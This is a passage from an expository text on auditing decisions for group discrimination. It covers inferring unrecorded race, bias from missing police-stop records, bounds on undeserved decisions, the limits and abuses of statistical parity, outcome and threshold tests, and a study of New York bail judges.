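A regression will produce an estimate even when the groups do not overlap. Suppose a bank applies the same rule to both sexes, approving 20% of applicants who earn £20,000, 30% of those who earn £30,000, 40% of those who earn £40,000, and 60% of those who earn £60,000 or more. Equal numbers of people apply at each of six incomes: women at £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, and men at £60,000, £80,000 and £100,000. A regression that fits two parallel straight lines, one for each sex, will estimate that women are 20 percentage points less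 likely to get a loan than men with the same income. No man in the file has the same income as any woman, so this estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the lines are straight and parallel. An auditor who uses regression should first check where the groups overlap.

### When nobody recorded the group

Everything so far assumes that the file includes each person's group, but many files don't. American law generally bars credit card and car loan companies from requiring applicants to state their race, though the companies must still avoid racial discrimination. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when an auditor guesses each person's group.

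The best-known method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*. It starts from census figures on how common each surname is among people of each race, and where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(address | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the auditor scales the results so that each person's probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. The US consumer finance regulator used this method in a case that ended in a $98 million fine against a car loan company. Critics said the method exaggerated disparities, but nobody had explained why it would.

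An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. *Thresholding* assigns a person to a group if the probability is high enough and leaves out anyone whose race is too uncertain. *Weighting* counts a person with a 70% probability of being in group a as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b.

Suppose a richer area has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and a poorer area has 30 from a and 70 from b. The auditor knows these totals but not any individual's group. Chen and colleagues devised the first two lending policies in the table. In the third, the bank prefers group a. The table's figures are gaps in percentage points, calculated as group a's rate minus group b's.

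| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting | Range consistent with the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer area, nobody in the poorer | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Richer area: 70% of a, 80% of b. Poorer area: 20% of a, 30% of b | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Both areas: 80% of a, 60% of b | 20 | 8 | 3 | −52 to 60 |

In the first row, thresholding counts everybody in the richer area as group a, including 30 members of group b who got loans, and everybody in the poorer area as group b. It therefore misreports a difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between races. Weighting gives the right answer in this row because the bank treats neighbours alike.

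Weighting misestimates the gap when neighbours from different groups have different chances. It overstates group b's disadvantage if group b does better than its neighbours, as in the second row, and understates it if group b does worse. The third row should worry an auditor most, because the bank openly discriminates by race, yet weighting estimates a 20-point gap at about three points.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded race, using only the applicants' neighbourhoods to guess it. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the exaggeration worse. A lower threshold did better on these data because two errors partly cancelled out, but Chen and colleagues say one cannot count on that elsewhere.

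*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness* (2021) estimates the makeup of whole sets of people, such as everyone the bank accepted, without labelling individuals. Demographic disparity requires only the makeup of these sets. Another approach calculates a range for the gap instead of a single figure. In the table's second row, the bank made 73 loans in the richer area, where only 30 applicants belonged to group b, so at least 43 of the loans went to group a. Similar reasoning about both areas gives the range in the last column. This range contains the true gap whenever the totals are right, but it may be too wide to show even which group is worse off.

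Ramineni and colleagues extend this reasoning to data held in separate places. A bank might know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census gives occupation and ethnicity. Their method finds the combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, then calculates the gap for each. In 25,000 simulated audits, the resulting range always contained the true gap. When the average of each range was used as the estimate, the errors nearly cancelled out across all the audits, but they had a standard deviation of 15 points. A company that publishes only the average would hide most of its uncertainty. The simulations used three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as variables are added.

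### People missing from the records

Better labels cannot help with people who are missing from the records. Researchers have debated this problem most thoroughly in policing, where records cover the people officers stop but not those they notice and leave alone. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, comparing what happens to people after a stop will understate discrimination and may hide it altogether.

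Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 black people who behave in the same ways. The officers stop everyone they suspect of a serious crime, but they stop only black people for minor suspicious behaviour.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Force used in stops for serious crimes | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Force used in stops for minor behaviour | no stops | 20 of 200 |
| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 23% |
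| Force per person seen | 4% | 7% |

These officers discriminate both in whom they stop and in how they treat people suspected of serious crimes. Yet in the records, they use force in a larger share of stops of white people. If the records include the reason for each stop, an auditor can compare the serious cases and find the ten-point gap. But that comparison still misses 20 uses of force in stops that would not have happened if the people had been white.

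Knox and colleagues correct for this with ρ, the proportion of stops of minorities that officers would not have made if the person had been white. In those stops, a white person would have faced no force at all. So, among minority people the police stopped,

effect of race on force = force rate in minority stops − (1 − ρ) × force rate in white stops

In the example, ρ is 200/300 and the effect is 23.3% − 13.3% = 10 percentage points, or 30 of the 300 stops. This is correct because officers used force on 70 black people and would have used it on 40 if the black people had been white.

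They applied the correction to about five million stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, reanalysing a study by the economist Roland Fryer. The correction raised the estimated share of uses of force against black and Hispanic people that were due to race from about 10% to 39%. The estimated number of people whom officers handcuffed because of race rose from 10,000 to about 56,000.

The correction makes four assumptions: the records include every use of force; officers never stop a white person they would have ignored if that person belonged to a minority; officers are at least as likely to use force in stops they would make regardless of race as in discriminatory stops; and, once the analyst adjusts for the recorded circumstances, officers meet white and minority people in comparable situations. The last assumption is the hardest to believe and, as Knox and colleagues say, it cannot be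 tested with the stop records.

The result also depends heavily on ρ. Knox and colleagues took a value of 0.32 for black people from earlier research on New York stops, and a second study with a different method implied at least 0.34. But the stop records themselves are compatible with almost any value. The published percentages imply that a ρ of 0.10 would make about 19% of the force discriminatory instead of 39%, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size.

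Two published corrections make little difference. The *Erratum* (2020) changed one comparison in the text from eleven times the uncorrected estimate to nine times. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for black people in one table and slightly altered the estimates.

### Replies to the argument about police records

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, agree that the records are misleading, but object to measuring the effect of race only among people the police stopped. That effect can favour minorities even when officers discriminate against them both in stopping people and in using force. This can happen only if officers stop some people because they are white, which Knox and colleagues assume never happens.

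Zhao and colleagues instead compare the risk of force for everyone the police see:

ratio of risks = (ratio of force rates per stop) × (minority-to-white ratio among stops) / (minority-to-white ratio among people seen)

In the example above, this is 0.58 × 3 / 1 = 1.75, which matches 7% divided by 4%. In New York, black people faced force 1.29 times as often as white people per recorded stop. The correction raised the ratio to 13.6 using census survey data for the metropolitan area, and to between 16.7 and 32.3 using various parts of a national survey on contact with the police.

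None of these surveys counts the people whom officers see. Zhao and colleagues call them crude approximations, and the results vary considerably with the survey used. Where people live is an especially poor guide to whom officers see in places like Central Park, a police precinct with 25 recorded residents. Knox and colleagues were also sceptical of population figures because police often stop people who live elsewhere. The New York ratios are good evidence that 1.29 is too low, but they don't reliably show by how much.

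Gaebler and colleagues disagree more fundamentally. They consider a prosecutor deciding from a police report whether to charge someone. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. An analyst who has everything the prosecutor saw can therefore compare similar cases and estimate whether the prosecutor discriminated, without data on people whom officers chose not to arrest. The required assumption, which they call *subset ignorability*, is that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would have decided if told the person was white, or if told the person was black.

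They also point out that "everyone the police see" is not a natural starting point, since police may patrol a neighbourhood because of its racial makeup. Knox and colleagues accept that their analysis leaves out decisions about where to send officers.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied with a formal analysis of subset ignorability and complained that prominent studies still applied standard regressions to contaminated data. Their original paper explains that the assumption is doubtful for police use of force because an officer's sense of threat affects both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and no form records it reliably. Gaebler and colleagues concede that when one officer makes both decisions, it is hard to imagine changing the person's perceived race in between.

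Much of the dispute is about which question to ask. A prosecutor's office can treat the people it receives fairly even if the police should never have arrested some of them. Given good enough records, a comparison within strata can show whether the office treats people fairly, but it cannot show how much harm the arrests and charges did together. Knox and colleagues have the stronger argument about police force, because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and the records omit much of what the officer noticed.

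Later work has examined what researchers can still infer from the records. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) shows that, under assumptions like those of Knox and colleagues, the simple gap among recorded stops is a lower limit on the effect of race among people officers would stop if they saw them as members of a minority. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) examines how conclusions about New York change when several assumptions fail together. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using mobility data, which track where people go rather than where they live.

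Counting the people whom officers see would help more than any of these methods. Knox and colleagues propose doing this on roads, where cameras already photograph passing cars. Researchers could take a random sample of cars, link the number plates to police records, and learn whether the police stopped each driver.

The bank whose advertisements put women off has a similar problem. If those women had weaker records, the women who apply will have stronger records than the men, and equal acceptance rates will hide harsher treatment of women. As with the prosecutor, an auditor who has everything the loan officers saw can still test the lending decision. Measuring the combined effect of advertising and lending requires a count of the people who might have applied, which the bank could approximate by logging enquiries and recording who saw the advertisements.

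## Why decision rates cannot show who got what they deserved

Suppose the bank logs enquiries, records each applicant's group and keeps everything its loan officers saw. An auditor could then make good estimates of every gap described so far, but the records would still not show whether each applicant deserved a loan.

That missing column, M, is 1 for a person who deserves the favourable decision, by whatever standard the auditor has adopted, and 0 for a person who doesn't. A *mismatch* is a person who didn't get the decision they deserved, either a deserving applicant the bank refused or an undeserving one it accepted.

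For any set of people in the file, we can fill in M with the opposite of D for everyone in the set and with the same value as D for everyone else. The people in the set are then the only mismatches, and no decision has changed. The same decisions are therefore compatible with a bank that gave everyone what they deserved, a bank that gave nobody what they deserved, and anything in between. Many of these possibilities would look absurd to someone who knew the applicants, but ruling them out requires knowledge of the applicants.

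### What the share of deserving people adds

An auditor might learn something about desert from outside the file. For example, a panel could study a random sample of applications and estimate that half of the female applicants deserve loans. Let q be the share of a group that deserves the favourable decision and p the share that receives it. Let x be the share that both deserves it and receives it. Then q − x of the group are deserving people whom the bank refused, and p − x are undeserving people whom it accepted, so

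share of mismatches = p + q − 2x

The overlap x cannot be larger than p or q. It also cannot be smaller than 0, or than p + q − 1, because the people who are deserving, accepted or both make up p + q − x of the group, which cannot exceed 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible x into the formula gives

**|p − q| ≤ share of mismatches ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)**

The bank lends to 40 of 100 women. If 50 of the women deserve loans, there are between 10 and 90 mismatches. There are 10 if all 40 loans go to deserving women, since the bank then refuses the other 10 who deserve one. There are 90 if all 40 loans go to undeserving women, since the bank then also refuses all 50 who deserve one.

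The width of the range is twice the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, so the range is narrow only when nearly everyone or nearly no one is accepted, or nearly everyone or nearly no one is deserving. If a bank lends to 5 of 100 people and 90 of them deserve loans, between 85 and 95 of the decisions are mismatches. In a case like this, an auditor can use the rates to show that most decisions were mismatches, but only because the auditor knows q from another source.

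A mismatch between what people deserved and what they got does not always give someone a reasonable complaint. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, imagines a city that must decide which houses to clear of lead paint. Failing to treat a house with lead may poison a child, while treating a house without lead costs little, so the city treats every house. Some owners get work they did not need, but nobody can reasonably complain. An auditor who cares only about deserving people whom the bank refused can use a separate range, from max(0, q − p) to min(q, 1 − p), which for the 100 women is between 10 and 50 people. Even the ten may not have been wronged, if the bank had money for only 40 loans and chose fairly among the 50 women who deserved one.

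### Three banks

The next table shows three imaginary banks, each with 100 applicants from group a and 100 from group b. All of Cedar's applicants have clean payment records, which is enough to deserve a loan at Cedar.

| | Deserve a loan | Receive a loan | Deserve and receive one | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, group a | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ash, group b | 50 | 50 | about 25 | about 50 |
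| Beech, group a | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Beech, group b | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Cedar, group a | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cedar, group b | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Ash studies the applications from group a and lends to the people who deserve loans, but it draws lots among group b. The draw gives loans to about 25 people who do not deserve them and refuses about 25 who do, and the total number of mismatches would usually fall between 40 and 60. The rate gap is still zero. Fleisher describes a college that similarly chooses white applicants accurately and black applicants at random. (Fleisher's college admits equal numbers from each group although four times as many white people apply, so it does not satisfy parity, which requires equal rates.) Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, report this objection under the name "laziness". The difference in accuracy need not involve ill will, because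 a lender with thousands of past customers from one group and a few dozen from the other may have no good way to tell which of the second group's applicants deserve loans.

Beech makes no mistakes, yet it has a rate gap of 30 points. Its ratio of acceptance rates is 0.50, far below four-fifths, while Ash's is 1. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the rule a crude test that will often flag the wrong practices and miss the ones it should flag. These two banks are an extreme example, because the rule wrongly flags Beech and misses Ash.

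If Beech had to accept the same share p of each group, its mismatches would be at least |p − 0.60| of group a and |p − 0.30| of group b. These shares add up to at least 0.30 for any p, so at least 30 people would get a decision they did not deserve. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, also objects to enforcing parity where groups differ, calling the result "blatantly unfair" to the individuals the lender selects for random treatment.

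Cedar refuses everyone, so the groups have equal acceptance rates both overall and among people with the same payment record. It therefore satisfies statistical parity and conditional statistical parity, yet it wrongs all 200 applicants. The CDD does not detect this either, because it leaves out strata in which the bank accepted nobody.

Cedar's applicants did not get what they deserved, whether or not that counts as unfair. If fairness is purely comparative, Cedar is harsh or foolish rather than *unfair*, because it treats like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness describes other accounts, on which an algorithm can be unfair just because it is inaccurate.

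### What conditioning adds

The same bounds apply within each stratum, and dividing a group into strata may narrow the range of possible mismatches but cannot widen it. Elm Bank, from the earlier comparison of people with the same record, lent to 28 of the 40 women with clean records and 12 of the 60 women with missed payments. The table shows how many of these 100 women could be mismatches, depending on what the auditor knows about who deserved a loan.

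| What the auditor knows | Possible mismatches |
|---|---|
| 40 of the 100 women deserve loans | 0 to 80 |
| 36 of the 40 with clean records deserve loans, and 4 of the other 60 | 16 to 32 |
| All 40 with clean records deserve loans, and none of the others | exactly 24 |

In the last row, a person's payment record determines whether they deserve a loan. Everyone in a stratum is then equally deserving, so q is either 0 or 1 and the range narrows to a single value. The auditor can also identify the women who did not get what they deserved, namely the 12 with clean records whom Elm refused and the 12 with missed payments to whom it lent. By the same standard, Elm refused 24 deserving men and lent to four undeserving ones. Elm still satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly.

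When the factors determine which applicants deserve approval, the auditor can find people the bank treated badly without comparing groups. A refusal rate of 30% among deserving applicants shows that the bank treated 30% of them badly. Comparing groups is still useful for finding out whether the bad treatment affected one group more.

Legitimate factors rarely determine so completely who deserves what. A missed payment may result from carelessness or from a week in hospital, and most files do not record which. A weaker assumption is that, within each stratum, the same share q of each group is deserving. By the lower bound, the share of mismatches is then at least |p_a − q| in group a and |p_b − q| in group b, and these two bounds add up to at least |p_a − p_b|. Under this assumption, a conditional rate gap means that some people got a decision they did not deserve.

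At Oak Bank, 50 women and 50 men had clean records, and the bank lent to 30 of the women and 40 of the men. If equal shares of each deserved loans, at least ten of these 100 people got a decision they did not deserve. The stratum with missed payments has the same gap and the same numbers of women and men, so the same assumption implies at least ten more there. But the figures do not show who these people are. Among those with clean records, Oak may have refused ten deserving women or lent to ten undeserving men.

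If the shares of deserving people may differ between the groups, the bound becomes

mismatches in a + mismatches in b ≥ |(p_a − p_b) − (q_a − q_b)|

with each term a share of its own group. An auditor can use this to work out how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the gap. At Oak, the men would need to include 20 percentage points more deserving applicants than women with the same payment record. A critic of the audit would have to say what could produce so large a difference.

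Even when the groups have equal shares of deserving people, a gap does not necessarily mean that the bank was unfair. Fleisher retells an example by the philosopher Brian Hedden in which each person receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then enters one of two rooms at random.

| | Coins and their chance of heads | Expected heads | Share for whom the rule predicts heads |
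|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 of 20 | 60% |
| Room B | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% | 10 of 20 | 50% |

The rule predicts heads whenever the label is above 50%, which is the best anyone could do. It will still be wrong about roughly four people in room A and eight in room B, and there is a ten-point gap between the rooms even though they have the same expected number of heads. These differences arise because the labels in room A are more informative, not because anyone was treated unfairly. A bank with detailed records from one town and sparse records from another could be in the same position.

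An auditor needs several assumptions to conclude from a conditional gap that the bank treated one group worse than that group deserved. The gap must be too large to be due to chance, and the data must include the right people. Within each stratum, the groups must have equal shares of deserving applicants, or shares too close to explain the gap. The auditor also needs some reason to think that the bank wrongly refused members of one group rather than wrongly accepted members of the other. To call the treatment unfair as well as undeserved, the auditor must also rule out that the bank had worse evidence about one group and used it as well as it could. The decisions alone cannot establish any of this. Data on later outcomes can support some of these assumptions, to the extent that outcomes reflect what people deserved.

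### Adding more measures

Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of tests, however long, can certify that a decision maker treats two groups alike. Each test compares the groups' averages of a quantity calculated from people's features. The proof represents the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test checks one direction in that space, so any finite number of tests leaves some directions unchecked, and the groups may differ in one of them. For instance, a bank that scores applicants might accept equal shares of women and men at a cut-off of 0.70 but unequal shares at 0.80. Unlike earlier impossibility results, the theorem does not depend on unequal base rates.

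Smola and Smola also show that, under standard mathematical assumptions, adding well-chosen tests shrinks the worst difference that can remain hidden. Their standard is very demanding, since any statistical difference between the groups' data counts as a violation, including differences that nobody has a reason to care about.

The theorem concerns differences between groups, but decision rates would not show who got what they deserved even if the groups did not differ. If the two groups at Cedar were identical in every respect, every comparison between them would come out equal, and the bank would still have refused 200 deserving people.

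### How a decision maker can abuse parity

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) contains the best-known objections to statistical parity. It describes decision makers who keep the rates equal while treating individuals in ways the paper calls "blatantly unfair".

A lender hostile to group b could satisfy parity by deliberately lending to the group's worst applicants, then point to their defaults as proof that lending to group b wastes money. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They admit that it makes no business sense, but parity does not prevent it. A lender that picks at random, like Ash, can build the same bad track record unintentionally. Dwork and colleagues also mention a variant that apparently occurs in hiring. When auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, the firm takes less care to invite the strongest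 ones, who might have competed well for the job. The interview rates look fair, and the firm's explanation for hiring so few of those candidates may seem plausible.

Ignorance can have a similar effect. Suppose that families in a minority group steer their most talented children towards engineering and the less talented towards finance, while other families do the reverse. An employer that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among people who studied finance. It may hire at equal rates from both groups and still choose the less talented people from the minority. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so hiding it from the employer would make things worse.

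A decision maker can also satisfy parity for a group while targeting part of it. Dwork and colleagues use the example of an advertiser that wants to avoid people with AIDS when the law protects everyone with HIV. If one in ten people with HIV has AIDS, the advertiser can refuse everyone with AIDS and a random tenth of the people without HIV. The refusal rate is then 10% both for people with HIV and for people without it, and the advertiser loses a little other business.

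Dwork and colleagues list further abuses in an appendix, and parity would expose several of them. For example, a bank that uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race will normally produce a racial gap, and they credit parity with neutralising such stand-ins. Other abuses would hardly affect the rates. In "reverse tokenism", a bank accused of refusing someone because of her race points to an obviously better-qualified white applicant whom it also refused. The bank needs to refuse only one such applicant to have an answer to every accusation of this kind.

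Dwork and colleagues propose that similar people should receive similar treatment. Someone first has to define a distance from 0 to 1 between every two applicants, suited to the decision being made. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 0.1. This would stop Ash from choosing carefully in one group and drawing lots in the other, provided the distance put deserving people in the two groups close together. It would not stop Cedar, because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, giving everyone the same chance always satisfies their condition, and that chance can be zero. They rely on the decision maker's interests to rule out useless policies, which is reasonable for a bank that wants to make money but less so for a prison.

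The proposal also depends on a distance measure, and deciding how alike two people are for the purpose of a loan goes a long way towards deciding who deserves a loan. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

### A gap as a reason to investigate

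Rates can be equal when people are treated unfairly, as these examples show, or unequal when they are treated fairly, as Beech shows. This doesn't make the rates worthless. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and of a later paper, and found the case against parity "rather weak". Fleisher argues that similar counterexamples exist for every statistical fairness criterion in the literature, so they are hardly a reason to discard parity alone.

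Fleisher responds by treating the criteria as evidence. An innocent suspect's fingerprints may be on a murder weapon because somebody stole it from them, and a guilty suspect may have worn gloves, but detectives still look for fingerprints. Similarly, a violated criterion is a reason to suspect unfairness, though further facts can outweigh it or explain it away.

A large gap in decision rates is a stronger reason to investigate when fair decision makers rarely produce one. Suppose that 100 of a country's 1,000 banks treat women worse than they deserve, and that 80 of those 100 have a large gap. If 180 of the other 900 banks also have one, then 80 of the 260 banks with large gaps, or 31%, mistreat women. That is three times the share among all banks, so a large gap is a good reason to inspect a bank. But if women in this country tend to have shorter credit histories, and 630 of the other 900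 banks have large gaps as a result, the share is only 11%, so a large gap is almost no evidence that a bank mistreats women.

The same reasoning explains why a gap is almost conclusive evidence of a fault in some settings. In a lottery for school places, no child deserves a place more than another, and a properly run draw will produce rates that differ between groups only by chance. A large gap among thousands of children would mean that the draw had gone wrong.

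In an example from Dwork and colleagues, comparing whole groups reveals an abuse that checking whether similar people are treated alike would miss. Suppose a minority makes up 100 of 1,000 people, and 90 of its members have low credit scores, as do 90 of the 900 people in the majority. An advertiser who dislikes the minority sends a hostile message to everyone with a low score, which drives away 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Conditional parity holds if the auditor controls for credit score, because people with the same score are treated identically. The 80-point gap between the groups is a good reason to ask why the advertiser sent the message.

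A gap in decision rates can also determine who must give an explanation, as in American disparate impact cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that Duke Power's diploma rule would have been lawful if the company had shown that the job required it. It makes practical sense to require the decision maker to give the justification, because a bank knows why it refused people and they usually do not. The drawback is that Beech must defend a policy with nothing wrong in it. Nobody will ask Ash for an explanation, so an inspector should also read a random sample of files from banks that have no gap.

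Evidence of this kind loses its value when the decision maker starts to manage it. Fleisher compares this to burying one's head in the sand, which changes what a person learns about an approaching danger without making anyone safer. A bank that knows inspectors look only at the rate gap can close it by drawing lots among the group with the lower rate. Its figures would resemble Ash's, and an inspector could no longer take equal rates as a sign that nothing was wrong.

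### A gap as a fact about groups

Some people object to a gap even when every individual got what he or she deserved. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) traces parity to "collectivist egalitarianism", a view of distributive justice concerned with how groups fare. On this view, Beech's figures could matter even though nobody at Beech made a mistake. Half as many people in group b get the money to open a shop, which also affects their children and neighbours. The paper gives the standard objections that parity ignores merit and reduces efficiency. These are objections to forcing Beech to lend equally, but not to regarding the gap as something bad that someone other than the bank might correct.

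When groups differ in what they deserve, the cause of the difference may itself be unfair. Fleisher makes a related argument about unequal rearrest rates among black and white defendants in Florida, which he attributes to unfair social structures, such as unequal economic opportunities and biased arrests. If group b has fewer applicants with good records because banks refused its members credit for a generation, then Beech's gap partly measures that history, although no one could distinguish this cause from others using the figures alone.

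Bargh and colleagues note that researchers have used statistical parity to study the overrepresentation of minorities in the Dutch criminal justice system. Researchers can measure how often members of a minority are imprisoned without first deciding whether each prisoner deserved the sentence. That rate matters to families who lose a parent's income and to people deciding whether to trust the police.

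Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. The warning applies most strongly to a formula's scores, because a judge may ignore them. The detention rate is closer to what happens to people, since it counts those the court actually locked up, but it leaves out how long they were held and whether they still had a job when they got home.

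## Adding outcomes to test whether differences were warranted

Beech Bank lent to 60% of one group and 30% of the other. The obvious defence is that the groups differ in how likely they are to repay. An auditor can't confirm this from the bank's decisions alone, but might be able to using its repayment records. With these outcomes, the auditor can worry less about which recorded factors to hold constant and can try to compare people who were equally likely to repay.

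### The missing outcomes

The bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, which is the selective labels problem again. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine, called verification bias, to the 1980s. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, studies of those patients can misjudge how well doctors diagnose everyone else.

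A bank's repayment records cover only the people it accepted, so they can hide differences among those it refused. Suppose a bank lends to 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, and 90% of borrowers of each sex repay. If 80% of the refused women and 30% of the refused men would also have repaid, the bank turned away 48 women and 12 men who would have repaid, and its records would not show this. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality in the whole population. One popular measure, the share of applicants who would repay that get loans, is useless if the auditor calculates it only among accepted people, because it is then 100% for every group.

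A lender that learns only from its own customers may never discover its mistakes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them succeed. Retraining on those people pushes the model to put as much weight on the feature as its settings allow, regardless of how the rejected people would have done.

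### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs no outcomes for refused people. If a lender demands more of black applicants than of white ones, the black applicants who get loans should repay more often than white borrowers. A higher repayment rate among black borrowers is therefore a sign of a double standard, even if black applicants as a whole are less creditworthy. Researchers have applied the test to police searches, mortgages and scientific publishing.

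Becker's reasoning concerns the applicants who only just got a loan, but the average in the books covers all borrowers. Jung and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank that lends to anyone at least 90% likely to repay. Its white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and its black applicants either a 99% or a 50% chance. White borrowers repay 95% of the time and black borrowers 99%, so the test wrongly indicates a double standard. This problem, called *infra-marginality*, arises because the average depends on how far borrowers are above the cut-off as well as on where the cut-off is.

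The same problem can hide a real double standard:

| | Applicants and their chance of repaying | Cut-off | Loans | Borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 at 95%, 40 at 75% | 70% | 100 | 87% |
| Women | 50 at 87%, 50 at 75% | 85% | 50 | 87% |

The bank refuses 50 women who are exactly as likely to repay as 40 of the men it accepts, yet the repayment rates match.

### Threshold tests

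An auditor who knew every applicant's chance of repaying would see the two cut-offs in that table. But the 50 refused women never received loans, so there is no record of whether they would have repaid. If their chance of repaying was 75%, the bank held them to a higher standard than men. If it was 40%, a single cut-off of 70% would explain every decision. The number of loans and the repayment rate would be the same in both cases.

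*Threshold tests* try to settle such questions by jointly estimating the cut-offs and the spread of risk within each group. Simoiu and colleagues introduced the method in a 2017 study of policing in North Carolina. According to Jung and colleagues, that study found that infra-marginality had probably made the outcome test misleading there. Other researchers later used the method on traffic stops across the United States.

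The method looks for the combination of cut-offs and risks that best fits the observed rates. Several combinations may fit equally well, as the example of the refused women shows. The analyst then chooses between them partly by making assumptions about how the risks are distributed, which Jung and colleagues consider an important weakness. They also think the test is too technical for many of the people who would need to use it.

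### Bail decisions in New York

Better evidence about refused people is available where chance determines who decides each case. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the chance assignment of New York City judges who decide whether defendants go free before trial.

The data covered all 1,458,056 arraignments, the hearings held shortly after arrest, between November 2008 and November 2013. Dropping cases that ended at the hearing, among others, left 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Defendants counted as released if they went free without conditions or paid bail, and as detained if they could not pay. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. The outcome was *misconduct*, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

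Judges work shifts on a rota, and coordinators spread defendants among the open courtrooms, so police and lawyers have little chance to pick a judge. Judges who work in the same court at the same times therefore see similar defendants. Arnold and colleagues checked whether lenient judges got a different mix of cases and found no clear sign that they did.

They needed to know how many defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everybody. They estimated this separately for black and white defendants:

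1. For each judge, calculate the release rate and the rate of misconduct among the people released.
2. Plot one rate against the other. Misconduct tends to rise with leniency, because lenient judges release riskier people.
3. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would reveal the average risk of all defendants, since every judge's defendants are typical.

The main estimates were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for black defendants. These figures correspond to the share of deserving people in the last section, and can be used to work out how judges treated people who would have behaved the same way. The table shows a rough version of this calculation, based on citywide totals.

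| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 563 | 464 |
| Released, misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate among people who would not commit misconduct | 563 of 654 (86.1%) | 464 of 564 (82.3%) |
| Release rate among people who would | 204 of 346 (59.0%) | 231 of 436 (53.0%) |

Arnold and colleagues combine the two gaps into one figure. If μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, then

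**remaining gap = (1 − μ) × (gap among people who would not) + μ × (gap among people who would)**

Here μ is about 0.39, so the remaining gap is 0.61 × 3.8 + 0.39 × 6.0, or about 4.7 points. Arnold and colleagues did this calculation for each judge, adjusting for court and time. They found that 4.2 points of the adjusted 6.8-point gap, or about 62%, remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Closing the remaining gap would have meant releasing about 2,600 more black defendants a year. They estimate that 87% of judges favoured white defendants in this sense.

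The usual method, holding recorded factors constant, gave a different answer.

| Held constant | Release gap, white minus black (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 |
| Court and time | 6.8 |
| Court, time, charge, criminal history and other recorded facts | 5.2 |
| Court, time and misconduct potential | 4.2 |
| All of these | 3.5 |

Comparing the last three rows shows that omitted-variable bias raises the 5.2-point figure by about 1.7 points, while included-variable bias, which comes from adjusting for factors such as criminal history and type of charge, lowers it by about 0.7. An auditor with only the recorded facts could not have known the size of either error.

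### How far to trust the estimate

Extending the line is the obvious potential weakness. The extension is needed because no judge released every defendant, but it is short because several released a high proportion. When Arnold and colleagues tried a straight line and a simple curve instead, each gave a remaining gap of 5.4 points, compared with 4.2 points, their most cautious figure.

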